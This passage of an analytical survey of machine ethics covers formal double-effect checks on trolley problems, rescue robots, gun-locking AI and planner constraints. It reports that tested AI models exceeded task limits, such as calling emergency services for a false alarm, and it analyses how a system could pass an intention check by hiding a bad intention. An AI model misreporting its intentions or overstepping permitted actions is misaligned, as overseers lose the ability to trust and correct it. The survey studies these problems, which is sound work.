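| **Prove an ordinary "if … then" with a false "if" part** | 0.17 s | 0.34 s |
| **Try to prove an absurd counterfactual** | 19.7 s | 120.7 s |

In the worst case, the search goes through every subset of the premises, and 15 premises have 32,768 subsets. The last row is slow mainly because of timeouts. It is also the worrying one, since a robot that asks whether an action is forbidden will usually be looking for a proof that doesn't exist. (On two trolley cases with just under 40 formulas each, the checks of moral conditions took about a second in total.)

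The definition of a counterfactual also seems too permissive, because it would let a negligent robot prove that its omission made no difference. If the premises include a record that the patient died at time 6, one can keep that record, discard the premises about how ventilators work, and prove that she would have died at 6 even if the robot had reconnected the ventilator at 5.

Nobody has compared ShadowProver with other provers on the full calculus. Govindarajulu and colleagues explain that no similar reasoner for DCEC exists, and they leave proving the algorithm sound and complete to future work. For better-established modal logics, *Solving Quantified Modal Logic Problems by Translation to Classical Logics* (2022) compared many provers on the same problems. Together, the systems that translated modal formulas into higher-order logic proved 1.1% more theorems than the purpose-built modal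 provers and disproved 45% more false conjectures.

### Speed, axioms and outside use

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that DCEC inherits the undecidability of first-order logic. No program can determine for every set of premises whether a given formula follows, so a prover may search forever for a proof that doesn't exist. They reply that people who verify software and formalise physics succeed despite the same limit, and that libraries of common proof patterns would help. But the robot on the ward has to act by time 5, so it can't leave a prover running overnight as an engineer verifying software can.

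The architecture in the 2014 akrasia paper is a more practical answer. A fast, shallow layer first decides whether a situation calls for moral reasoning at all. If it does, a second layer looks for a similar past decision, and the robot uses DCEC only if that fails to give a confident answer. This saves time in routine cases, but if the first layer doesn't recognise an emergency, the robot never reasons about its duties.

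Another objection is that people have to write all the axioms. In the trolley example, the duty to save the two people is one of the premises. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that they would rather derive it from something more basic, but that the set-up resembles experiments in which people are told to save the pair. That is a fair defence of the example as a model of those experiments, but the designers of a hospital robot would have to foresee each kind of emergency, or give the robot a general duty to protect life and enough medical knowledge to apply it.

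DCEC has had some use outside Rensselaer, though less of it has involved duties. Peveler, Govindarajulu and colleagues (*Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems*, 2017) worked with IBM researchers on a meeting room that tracks what the people in it believe, so that it can correct someone who missed part of the discussion. They didn't use the deontic part of the calculus.

Vacura, at the University of Economics in Prague, turned the vocabulary of DCEC into an ontology, a formal catalogue of kinds of things and relations that different programs can share. His case study is navigation for autonomous vehicles, which must handle drivers who signal right and then turn left. The ontology stores the content of each agent's beliefs separately, so two agents can contradict each other without making the whole database inconsistent. It also adds explicit permissions and prohibitions. But Vacura made the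 inference rules optional to keep the ontology lightweight, so his work is stronger evidence that DCEC's vocabulary is useful than that its logic is.

Two projects from 2025 use other foundations. Gupta and colleagues build on answer set programming. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) analyses the Act's logical structure to prepare it for formalisation in a framework such as LogiKEy, which embeds many logics in higher-order logic. Such a framework lets designers try several logics of obligation on the same rules before committing a machine to one.

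## When saving some people harms others: the doctrine of double effect

A robot with a duty to protect life may be able to save two people only by doing something that kills a third. The doctrine of double effect permits a harmful act if the good outweighs the harm, the agent doesn't intend the harm, and the harm isn't a means to the good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, causing a harm as a foreseen side effect is sometimes permissible even where causing it as a means to the same end would not be. In the usual medical example, a doctor may give a dying patient enough morphine to stop her pain, knowing that it might shorten her life, but may not give the same dose in order to kill her.

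Govindarajulu and Bringsjord turned the doctrine into checks that a theorem prover can run, and tried them on two trolley problems. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people, P1 and P2, who can't get off the track in time. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill a third person, P3. In the second, there is no switch, but the agent can push P3 in front of the trolley, which will kill P3 and stop the trolley. Most people accept switching and reject pushing. The doctrine's reason for the distinction is that switching saves P1 and P2 whether or not P3 is on the side track, while pushing saves them only because the trolley hits P3.

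Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give this match with ordinary judgement as one reason for automating the doctrine. They cite experiments by Marc Hauser and colleagues with 19 trolley problems, in which people's choices fitted the doctrine whatever their background. But they also cite a study by Bertram Malle and colleagues, who found that people judge such cases differently when a robot acts. Hauser's experiments are therefore weaker evidence about what people would accept from a robot.

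### The formal conditions

Let Γ be the robot's background theory and σ the situation, such as "a trolley is heading for two people". The sign ⊢ means "proves" and ⊬ means "doesn't prove". A function μ gives each fluent a value at each time. An effect is good if the action starts a fluent with a positive value or ends one with a negative value, and bad in the opposite cases. Agent *a* may do action α at time *t*, judged by its effects up to a time horizon *H*, if all of these hold:

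- Not forbidden: Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)).
- Net benefit: take the values of the fluents that α starts, subtract the values of those it ends, and add up the results for every time from t + 1 to H. Γ proves that the total is above a threshold γ.
- Good intended: Γ ⊢ I(a, t, g) for at least one good effect g. The net benefit has to stay above the threshold even without the other good effects.
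- Harm not intended: Γ ⊬ I(a, t, b) for every bad effect b.
- Harm not a means: Γ ⊢ ¬(b ▷ g) for every bad effect b and good effect g, where ▷ stands for "is a means to".

The preprint has an extra negation in the first formula, Γ ⊬ ¬O(…), so an action passes if it cannot be proved from the code that the action is *not* forbidden. Pushing would then pass under a consistent code that explicitly banned it, and switching would fail under one that explicitly permitted it. The condition in the accompanying text is "not forbidden", so the extra sign is presumably a slip. The published version has a similar problem in a later list, where Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write prohibitions as ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬φ), which is the form of a permission.

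Even without the extra sign, an action meets the condition if no ban on it can be proved from the code, so actions that nobody thought to include will pass. The 2006 method required a proof that the action was permissible. A designer would also have to decide what the robot does when the search for a ban runs out of time.

### Deleting the victim

The test for whether a harm is a means has three steps:

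1. List everything named in the harm. For "P3 is dead", that is just P3.
2. Delete every formula in Γ that mentions anything on the list.
3. Check whether the good still comes about. If it doesn't, the harm was a means to it.

(The printed formula subtracts the wrong set and keeps only the formulas that *do* mention P3, but the explanation in words makes the intention clear.)

In the switching case, deleting P3 leaves an empty side track. The trolley still turns onto it and the two people still live, so P3's death is a side effect. In the pushing case, deleting P3 removes the body that would have stopped the trolley. The trolley then kills the two people, so P3's death is a means. The test also gives the expected answer for a robot in intensive care that could end a patient's life support to get organs for five others. Without the patient, there are no organs.

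For the simulations, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord gave each death a value of −1 and everything else 0, and set the threshold at 0.5. The trolley moves one position per time step. P1 stands at position 4 on the main track and P2 at position 5. In the switching case, the trolley leaves the main track at position 3, and P3 stands at position 3 on the side track. In the pushing case, P3 lands at position 3 on the main track.

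| | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| **Formulas** | 39 | 38 |
| **Simulation without the action** | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| **Simulation with the action** | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| **Means test** | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| **Is the harm a means?** | no | yes |

The checks on bans and intentions took another 0.57 seconds for the two cases together. Switching passed every condition, and pushing failed only the means test. These times are short, but the theories are small compared with what a hospital would need.

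### Counting deaths that never happen

The benefit formula doesn't support the result for switching. It counts fluents that an action starts or ends, and switching neither starts nor ends the deaths of P1 and P2, because those deaths never happen. With the values above, an action can score more than 0 only by ending a fluent of the form "P is dead", which would mean bringing somebody back to life. Switching scores 0 if P3's death counts as an effect of the later collision, and less than 0 if it counts as an effect of the switch. The condition about intending a good effect has the same problem, because switching doesn't start the survival of two people who were already alive.

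The obvious repair is to compare the outcomes with and without the action. If the agent does nothing, two people die, for a total of −2. If it switches the trolley, one dies, for a total of −1. The difference is 1, which is above the threshold. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated each case both with and without the action, and they write that the simulations help to compute the benefit, so they may have made this comparison. But it isn't in their formula, and it is crucial for a duty to protect life, since most rescues consist of preventing a death.

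The result also depends on the horizon, or how far ahead the robot looks. P1 and P2 would die at times 4 and 5, while the switched trolley reaches P3 at about time 6, so a robot that looked ahead only to time 5 would predict two rescues and no death. With a longer horizon, the formula counts a death again at every time step. A threshold of 0.5 then no longer means half a life, and a person who dies sooner counts for more than one who dies later.

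### Where the means test goes wrong

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their test is "far from perfect" and gives odd results when the two effects involve the same objects. In their example of hitting a window with a bat, the test lists both the bat and the window, so it deletes both, which leaves no window to break.

Suppose a drug cures Ann but makes her nauseous. "Ann is nauseous" names Ann, so the test deletes every formula about her, including those that say the drug cures her. The remaining formulas no longer imply her recovery, so the test counts her nausea as a means to it. The same happens with every side effect that a patient suffers from her own treatment, so a robot nurse using this test could hardly treat anyone.

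The test's result can also depend on how a designer names an action. Suppose a robot can redirect an oxygen supply from Ann to a room with two other patients, and Ann will die without it. Her death doesn't help them, because they would get the oxygen even if she somehow survived. If the action is named "send the oxygen to room 2", it remains after the test deletes everything about Ann, so her death counts as a side effect. If it is named "take the oxygen from Ann", the test deletes the action too. The two patients then die, so her death counts as a means.

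### The missing duty, regret and alternatives

The trolley example works only because its designers wrote in by hand a duty to save P1 and P2 that leaves out P3. A general duty to protect life would include him, and the calculus would then produce a contradiction, as it did with the two swimmers. It would imply that none of the three dies, although P3 dies in the simulation.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's informal version of the doctrine also has a condition about regret. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather be in a different situation and not have to act. They leave this condition out of the formal version in their first paper, but split it into two formulas in their later paper on counterfactuals. In the first, the agent wants to be in a situation where some permissible action has no bad effects. In the second, it believes that it wouldn't do the harmful action in such a situation.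 Proving the first formula took about 0.78 seconds, and proving the second took about 8.4 seconds.

That proof assumes, as common knowledge, that any agent outside a dilemma will do something with only good effects. It applies this assumption to the robot without testing whether it holds for that particular robot.

They interpret the regret condition as meaning that the action is unavoidable, but none of the other conditions requires this. If the trolley had a brake that the robot could pull without hurting anyone, switching would still satisfy all the other conditions. A robot designed to protect life needs a further rule requiring it to look for a harmless option first.

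A 2019 restatement by Govindarajulu and colleagues ties the conditions more closely to the agent's beliefs, requiring it to believe that the action isn't forbidden and that its benefit exceeds the threshold. This seems better for judging blame than for ensuring safety, because a robot that wrongly believes the drug is harmless can meet the conditions. The restatement also allows an agent to use a harm as a means if it knows that only it will be harmed. Otherwise, someone who jumps in front of the trolley to save two strangers would violate the doctrine.

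### Tracing causes in a logic program

An earlier system handles prevented deaths better. In *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) implemented a version of the event calculus in answer set programming. They were responding to a program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya, in which the case descriptions label the killing as intentional in the pushing case and unintentional in the switching case, and a separate rule forbids intentional killing. Berreby and colleagues object that the programmer has already done the moral reasoning by choosing these labels, and has to do it again for each new story.

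Their own program describes the trolley without any moral terms and adds the doctrine as a separate layer. Five people stand on the main track, one on the side track and one on a bridge, and the agent can either switch or push. Chains of "consequence" link each action to the events that follow from it. For deaths that don't happen, there is a separate rule. Roughly, one event prevents another if:

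- it ends a condition that the other event needs, directly or further down the chain;
- everything else the other event needs is in place;
- the other event doesn't happen.

The program derives that switching prevents the crash with the five people. Pushing the man from the bridge leads to a crash with him, and that crash prevents the one with the five. A harmful event that prevents another harmful event is a means, so pushing is impermissible. Switching is the only permitted action, as in the other system.

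In the printed solution for the switching case, the train is on both tracks at time 1, because at time 0 the switch puts it on the side track while it also moves forward along the main track. The five survive because the program lets only one automatic event happen at a time and gives priority to the movement on the side track. The moral verdict is the expected one, but the program models the train's movement incorrectly, and a robot would need to get both right.

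The two systems weigh lives differently. Berreby and colleagues require the good to be at least equal to the harm, so they would allow a switch that kills one person to save one. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's threshold of 0.5 would rule it out. Berreby and colleagues' logic program also compares events in pairs instead of adding them up. If an action caused three crashes that killed one person each and prevented one crash that would have killed two, each comparison would be one death against two, and the action would pass.

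Berreby and colleagues trace causes through the chain of events instead of asking whether the outcome would have happened anyway. They give the example of Suzy, who breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw his own. The bottle would have broken without her throw, but she still broke it. Similarly, if one of two faulty robots on a ward pulls out a patient's breathing tube, it should still be held responsible even if the other was about to do the same.

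They also combine the rule about intention with the rule about means, on the grounds that using an event as a means amounts to intending it, so they don't have to represent intentions. But a robot that switches the trolley because it wants P3 dead then gets the same verdict as one that only wants to save the five.

### Changing one fact at a time

Pereira and Saptawijaya later tested the means condition with counterfactuals, asking whether the good would still have come about without the harm. Martin Bentzen's 2016 version of the doctrine allows a similar test in a causal model, where an equation determines each fact from its causes. Felix Lindner and Bentzen developed this approach into a software library called HERA.

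For the pushing case, the equations might be:

- hit = push (the trolley hits P3 if the agent pushes him)
- stopped = hit
- saved = stopped

To test whether the collision is a means, we set "hit" to false, leave the other equations unchanged and recalculate. The trolley then doesn't stop and the two aren't saved, so the collision is a means. In the switching case, "saved" depends directly on the switch, so it stays true when "hit" is set to false.

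This is more precise than deleting a whole person. Ann's nausea no longer counts as a means to her recovery, because setting "nauseous" to false leaves the cure in place. The harm in the oxygen case also counts as a side effect, whatever the designer calls the action.

But this precision creates another difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of closeness. Suppose the model has a separate fact, "dead", with the equation dead = hit. If we set "dead" to false but P3 still gets hit, the trolley still stops and the two people are still saved. So his *death* isn't a means of saving them, and one can argue that the agent needed only his body in the way. If death is the only fact with a negative value, the doctrine permits pushing him.

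The other two systems avoid this problem because they are cruder. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord delete P3, so they never separate his death from the collision. Berreby and colleagues treat the crash as one event that both kills him and stops the train. So a designer who tests single facts also has to decide which facts are too close to a death to separate from it, and the equations don't determine which ones.

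### Triple effect and the loop

In a third trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main track and would bring the trolley to the two people from behind. P3 is on the loop, and his body would stop the trolley. Many people think switching is still permissible. But if P3 weren't there, the trolley would come round and kill the two, so under every means test described above, the collision with him is a means.

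The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to account for such cases. She distinguishes acting *in order to* bring something about from acting *because* it will happen. An agent can switch the trolley in order to get it away from the two people, and because it expects P3's body to stop the trolley from coming back, without switching it in order to hit P3. Under this doctrine, a harm may play a part in causing the good as long as the agent doesn't intend the harm.

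Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that their version of double effect subsumes triple effect. This is true in that any action that passes all their conditions also passes the ones about intention. But Kamm's doctrine is supposed to permit more than double effect does, and switching in the loop case fails their means test, so it would be permitted only if that test were turned off.

Without the means test, their system would also permit pushing, which failed no other test. The agent's only stated intention is to save P1 and P2, and no rule implies that an agent that pushes a man in front of a trolley intends the trolley to hit him. Berreby and colleagues in effect have such a rule, since they treat every means as intended, but it would also forbid switching in the loop case. They leave triple effect to future work, for which they say they need better ways to express intention. Both systems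 lack an account of which parts of a plan an agent intends, one that would distinguish the pusher from the person at the switch.

### Why the machine has to reveal its intentions

Whether a machine complies with the doctrine depends partly on its intentions, so two machines can behave identically when only one complies, and an observer could not tell which. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe two self-driving cars that have the same options and assign the same values to outcomes. Each must hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. The first does so only to spare the person, while the second has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the first car complies with the doctrine.

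An inspector also cannot work out a machine's intentions from the values it assigns alone. Most people value winning a million dollars highly, but few intend to win it, because they don't expect to succeed. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord think that intentions depend at least on value and the perceived chance of success, but they leave open how the two combine.

They conclude that nobody can check a black box, a system that shows only what goes in and what comes out. Asking it to state its intentions would mean trusting its answer. They require at least a "gray box", which exposes what it intends and what it regards as forbidden. Its internal design can be anything, including a neural network.

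Some planning programs come close already. In a STRIPS planner, each action has preconditions and a list of facts that it adds or deletes, and people give the program an explicit goal, which can serve as its intention. For these planners, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketch another definition of a means, in which a harm is a means to a good if the harm is a precondition of one action in the plan and a later action adds the good.

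As worded, the definition misses the most direct case. Suppose a plan is to kill a donor and then transplant the organs, where the transplant requires a dead donor and adds "the recipient is alive". The harm doesn't count as a means because it is a precondition of the action that adds the good, rather than of an earlier action. Counting preconditions of either action would fix this. The definition also doesn't require the earlier action to be related to the one that adds the good.

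Systems that learn to maximise a reward are harder to check, because they may have no explicit goal apart from the reward. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest breaking the system's state down into separate facts, so that a checker can distinguish good effects from bad ones, and specifying goal states. The checker then has an explicit goal to check, but somebody still has to show that the system's behaviour comes from that goal.

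An incomplete report is dangerous because the formal conditions treat an unreported bad intention as if it didn't exist. The system has to report at least one good intention, since the checker must prove there is one. But the condition on harm requires only that the checker *can't* prove a bad intention. The second car could therefore pass by reporting that it intends to spare the person, without mentioning the dog.

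## Duties to stop accidents and attackers

In the trolley problems, the agent knows in advance who will die, when and how. A machine that has to follow the second half of the First Law rarely knows this. The danger comes from something other than the machine, such as a hole in the ground or a man with a rifle, and the machine has to predict the harm in time to step in.

### A robot that heads off a fall

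In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a robot that could stop an accident in a very simple setting. The robot, A, drove across a 220 by 180 cm arena that contained a virtual hole 60 cm square. A second robot, H, stood in for a human. H couldn't detect the hole and drove straight at it, but it did steer away from obstacles.

A's software included a simulator. Every half second it tried out about 30 actions that A could take next, predicted where both robots would be over the following 10 seconds, and scored the danger to each. Winfield and colleagues explain the scoring with only four actions, where 0 is safe, 4 is a slow collision and 10 is a fall into the hole:

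| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| **Turn left** | 0 | 10 |
| **Go straight ahead** | 10 | 10 |
| **Turn right, into the human's path** | 4 | 4 |
| **Stand still** | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action least dangerous for the human, which here means turning right.

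When A drove alone, it avoided the hole every time. When H was heading for the hole, A intercepted it every time, coming close enough for H's own obstacle avoidance to turn it away. The rescue therefore depended on H swerving, which a person looking at a phone might not do. A also relied on a tracking system for the robots' positions and on the experimenters, who had programmed in the location of the hole.

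In a third trial, Winfield and colleagues added another stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, reports that in 33 runs A rescued both robots 3 times, one 16 times and neither 14 times, although it had time to save at least one. In the failures, A started towards one robot, detected the danger to the other and turned round, and kept switching between them until it was too late to save either. It did better when small differences in the starting positions or times led it to detect one danger first.

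Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought ethicists should decide on one, but almost any rule would have been better than letting A save neither. A commenter on Winfield's post quoted Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which a robot facing two equal harms picks one option at random and then sticks to it. Sticking to the choice is as important as making it, because A's simulator started afresh every half second. Restarting helped to correct its predictions, but a new random choice each time could have sent A back and forth just as before. Under input/output logic, the rescuer of Ann and Ben had a duty to save at least one of them, and a robot with that duty can still fail if nothing makes it keep to a choice.

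Winfield and colleagues write that their rule matches the First Law remarkably well. It fits the second half, on harm through inaction, better than the first, on injuring humans, because the robot will injure a human itself if the alternative is worse for her. The rule also conflicts with the doctrine of double effect. The robot keeps the human out of the hole by colliding with her, so every means test described above would count the collision as a harm used as a means and forbid it. That looks like a fault in the formal versions of the doctrine, since few people would object to a shove that saved them from a fall. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that later work put the design on humanoid robots, and *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) applied model checking to the original design.

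### Looking before acting

*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models on dangers that are harder to recognise than a hole at a known position. Each model controlled a simulated robot and the networked devices in a house, where the same smoke alarm could mean a pan about to ignite, a pan on fire, a resident cooking or a faulty sensor. The models failed 122 of 240 episodes. In 42 of those they did something the task forbade, such as calling the emergency services for a false alarm, and in 16 they left out a required intervention.

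The highest-scoring model, Astra, switched off the stove within 0.6 seconds of the alarm, before looking at any image, both when the pan was on fire and when the resident was making dinner. It had time to look, since the heating pan ignites 170 seconds after the alarm and the models that took a picture first typically stepped in after about 17 to 25 seconds. Another model, Gemma, made no forbidden interventions in the main runs, but it made only one of 20 required emergency calls across all its tests in that house.

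ElMallah and colleagues count an interrupted meal and an unreported fire as equal failures, although for a duty to protect life the second is far worse. Switching off the stove before checking is defensible if a mistake leads at worst to a cold dinner, but calling the fire brigade on the same evidence is harder to defend.

A machine can safely look first only if it can tell how long it has to act. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) generated 287 short videos of accidents from hospital injury reports. They asked models for the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury, which is the same kind of deadline as the one derived with the event calculus for the ventilator. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos.

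A machine that watches continuously must also decide, repeatedly, that nothing needs doing. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a system for this in *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*. When told what kind of help to give, it scored 42% on a measure that penalises both missed and needless responses, 6 points better than the best rival. When given only a general role, which is closer to a duty to protect life, it made 0.18 needless responses a minute, or about 11 an hour. Its closest rival made 7.65 a minute, but 11 an hour is still enough that a nurse would switch the system off.

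### A gun that locks itself

An attacker is harder to stop than an accident because the danger depends on what someone intends. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) proposes AI that guards guns. In its reimagined version of the shooting at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, the AI knows that the attacker has a rifle in his car and locks the rifle when he tries to use it in the car park. The AI has already alerted the Texas Rangers, whose own guarded guns still fire if he attacks people with a knife instead.

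To prove that the rifle should lock, the AI needs a premise about why killing is wrong. Bringsjord and colleagues argue that killing someone removes any chance of reaching that person's future goals. In their notation, the premise has the form Φ → O(a, ¬α), where Φ means that if agent *a* does α, an innocent person will no longer be able to pursue any goals. This works for shoppers but is less suitable for a hospital, since a newborn or a patient in a deep coma may not have goals in the required sense.

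They also define what it is to prevent someone from reaching a goal. Agent x prevents y from achieving goal g by doing action *a* if:

1. x knows that y wants g and intends to achieve it;
2. x knows that y intends to do something that will achieve g unless x blocks it;
3. x knows that doing *a* will block g;
4. x does *a*.

Their main additional premise forbids preventing another human from achieving their goals, except where the doctrine of double effect allows it. In the El Paso case, x is presumably the gunman and y is one of the shoppers.

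The definition is too strict to cover every gunman. If he fires into a crowd without knowing what anyone in it wants or plans, the first two conditions fail, and the AI can't use this premise to forbid the shot. The same happens if two gunmen fire at one shopper, each knowing that the other's bullet would kill her anyway. Her plans would be thwarted even if one man didn't fire, so condition 2 fails for both. The definition also doesn't cover accidents. Robot A didn't "prevent" H's fall in this sense, because H had no goal of falling.

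The definition does fit the AI itself, because the AI blocks the gunman's goal by locking his rifle. The further premise, read literally, would therefore forbid locking the rifle too, unless double effect permitted it. Restricting the premise to the goals of innocent people, as in Φ, would avoid this.

Bringsjord and colleagues ran two simulations with ShadowProver on a laptop. In one, the AI proves that the gunman must not fire, finds no proof of an exception under double effect, and locks the gun. ShadowProver took less than a second to prove that the lock was required. In the other, someone kills the attacker to save four police officers, and ShadowProver took 3 seconds to prove that the AI must not lock the rescuer's gun. If a gun stays locked until such a proof is complete, a 3-second delay could be too long in a gunfight.

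It is also unclear whether double effect permits the shot, because hitting the attacker is what stops him. The 2017 means test would permit it, but for an odd reason. The test deletes everything about the victim, here the attacker, and this removes the attack too. The officers then survive, so the attacker's death counts as a side effect. If we change only whether the bullet hits him, he goes on shooting, and the hit counts as a means.

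### What the system would have to know

Both proofs start from premises that already state what the attacker intends. Newswise publicity for the work describes simulations in which AI can "perceive a human's intent" in 2.3 seconds, but the simulations show only that a prover can quickly draw the right conclusion when it is given that intent. Determining the intent would be a much greater achievement.

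Bringsjord and colleagues require that a guarding AI be able to find out, for any human at any time, what that person intends and whether the intended act is forbidden. In practice, it would need to establish at least that the person means to fire at somebody, that the target is innocent, and that the shot isn't in defence of the shooter or anyone else. For the police, it would also need to know the officer's intentions, because the doctrine of double effect depends on them.

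Some of their ideas need much less. They suggest a car that won't start for a drunk driver, and a machine can measure alcohol. A rifle that never fires in a supermarket car park would need only its location, but it also wouldn't fire for a shopper trying to defend herself there.

Existing weapon detectors only have to recognise a gun, yet they still raise false alarms and miss real guns. In October 2025, police in Baltimore County handcuffed a student after an AI system flagged his empty crisp packet, even though school safety officials had quickly determined that he had no weapon, as Tsui and Sottile report in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*. In January 2025, the detection system at Antioch High School in Nashville missed the pistol a student used to shoot a classmate dead. The school district said the student was too far from the cameras, according to Axios' *Nashville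 reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025), and the detection company's chief executive told CNN's Musa that the gun wasn't visible.

In *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety*, Blad (2026) cites a safety consultant's warning that schools can reduce false alarms by lowering a detector's sensitivity, but then risk missing guns and knives. She also reports that a detector in Nashville found a loaded handgun in a student's backpack in March 2026.

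Because attackers are rare, even a system that judges intentions very accurately would mostly flag the wrong people. Suppose it assesses 100,000 gun carriers, one of whom is planning a murder, and is wrong about one person in 1,000. It will probably lock that person's gun, along with about 100 others. Most of the other owners lose nothing, but one who is under attack could die. The IEEE Computer Society made a similar point about guns that fire only for their owners, where a failure rate of 0.1% could still cause deaths.

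### Smuggled weapons and hackers

Bringsjord and colleagues consider the objection that criminals will use guns without AI, like the smuggled rifles used in the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris. They reply that the AI needn't be in the weapon, since AI systems in a "sensor-rich city like Paris" could have detected the attackers on their way and stopped them.

This answers the objection by greatly enlarging the proposal. A lock in a rifle needs to watch only one person, but the city-wide version has to be able to find out the intentions of *any* human at *any* time. Since nobody knows beforehand who the attackers are, its sensors would have to cover everyone. The same system could presumably also detect people planning a protest, but Bringsjord and colleagues don't discuss who would hold the information it collects or what else a government might do with it.

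They respond to the worry about hackers by proposing to build the ethical controls into hardware that nobody can alter, though they admit that the problem needs a longer discussion. Fixed hardware protects the AI's reasoning but not the information it starts from, so an attacker could still deceive the sensors. It also makes mistakes in the code hard to correct. This is more serious because they want the AI to follow ethics even where local law differs greatly from "standard Occidental ethical theories", so whoever chose the theory would overrule the law in a form that nobody could amend.

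### When the sensors disagree

A system with many sensors will receive contradictory reports, which is the problem facing the "adjudicator" machines of Bringsjord and colleagues. In their example, a military squad wants to destroy a former hospital where terrorists may be preparing an attack, but there may be civilians inside. Everything turns on the condition in double effect that the benefit must outweigh the harm. The adjudicator rates how strongly it believes that this condition *fails*, from 1 (at least one other agent believes it) to 4 (all of them do):

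| Latest report | Belief that the condition fails |
|---|---|
| **High-altitude drone: nobody is inside** | 3 |
| **Low-altitude drone, faulty: someone is both inside and not inside** | 2 |
| **Wall-penetrating radar: two people are assembling a weapon** | 1 |
| **Low-altitude drone, repaired: they are civilians with a car engine** | 3 |

The adjudicator concludes that double effect doesn't permit the strike. It also handles the faulty drone's contradiction well. It treats the drone as having given no verdict, so the contradiction doesn't spread as it would in the full calculus.

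The verdict is right, but the reasoning is fragile. Bringsjord and colleagues stress that their adjudicator weighs arguments, yet in this example the ratings depend on how many agents hold each view. At the end, two drones together outvote the radar, even though one reports civilians in the building and the other still reports that it is empty. Without the high-altitude drone, the vote would have been tied. Two sensors with the same fault could also outvote a working one.

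Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that they implemented only part of the reasoning in ShadowProver and took liberties in assuming the machines could perceive what the story requires.

### Is allowing harm as bad as causing it?

The adjudicator's caution prevents a wrongful strike, but if the radar had been right, the same caution would have allowed an attack on civilians. Whether the adjudicator should err this way depends on whether a duty to prevent harm is as strong as a duty not to cause it, which is an old moral dispute.

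People who rank the duties equally can argue that the victim dies either way. They can add that one common reason for being lenient with human bystanders doesn't apply to machines. An unlimited duty to rescue strangers would leave a person no life of their own, but a robot seems to give up nothing by keeping watch all the time.

People who think causing harm is worse can reply that a machine can usually meet all its duties not to cause harm at once, by keeping still, while duties to rescue conflict, as they did for robot A. Prevention also depends on predictions, and a mistaken one can harm somebody who has done nothing, like the student with the crisp packet. People can also refuse a rescue, and *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (2026), a test for robots that offer help unasked, requires robots to respect that refusal. A patient who declines a ventilator may release a robot from its duty to reconnect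 her, but she hasn't given it permission to injure her.

The two sides can agree on easy interventions, such as switching off a stove. They disagree when the machine has to hurt someone to prevent something worse, and in a system like Winfield's, a single number can represent that disagreement. In the table of four actions, a collision scores 4 and a fall scores 10, so the robot collides with the human to save her. A designer who thinks causing harm is worse than allowing it could multiply the score of any harm that the robot causes. With a multiplier of 2, the collision scores 8 and the robot still saves her, but with a multiplier of 3, it scores 12 and the robot lets her fall.

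## How obligations enter a machine's planning

Winfield's robot chose one action at a time. Many rescues require several steps in the right order. A planner is a program that works out such a sequence.

A planner starts from a current state, a list of actions and a goal. The state gives a value to every fact that the planner tracks, such as where the robot is. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. All other facts stay as they were. The goal is a condition on the final state. On the ward, two of the actions might be:

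- Go to the bed. Precondition: the robot is at the door. Effect: the robot is at the bed.
- Reconnect. Precondition: the robot is at the bed. Effect: the ventilator is on.

If the goal is "the ventilator is on", the planner can work backwards. Only reconnecting achieves the goal, and the robot must be at the bed to reconnect, so the plan is to go to the bed and then reconnect.

A designer can put a duty to protect life in four places:

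- A ban on actions or states. The planner rejects any plan that unplugs another patient's ventilator.
- A goal. The planner has to look for a way to get this patient's ventilator running.
- A ranking of whole plans. A plan that leaves the patient disconnected for one time step comes ahead of a plan that leaves her disconnected for two.
- A repair during execution. A robot that is carrying linen past the ward when the alarm sounds changes the plan it is already following.

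### A First Law for planners

Giving a planner only a goal is risky, because it accepts any sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagine a robot that fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. They propose two kinds of constraint to prevent this.

The constraint dont-disturb(C) protects a condition C throughout the plan. Let W₀ be the state at the start and W₁ to Wₙ the states after each of the plan's n actions. For every instance of C, such as each patient or each file, the plan has to satisfy:

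if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wⱼ, for every j from 1 to n

The constraint restore(C) covers only the end of the plan. If C is true in W₀, it must be true again in Wₙ, unless the goal requires it to be false.

Both constraints compare the plan's results with the starting state, so the agent doesn't have to fix anything that was already wrong. Because doing nothing satisfies any set of these constraints, they can't conflict as the duties to rescue Ann and Ben did.

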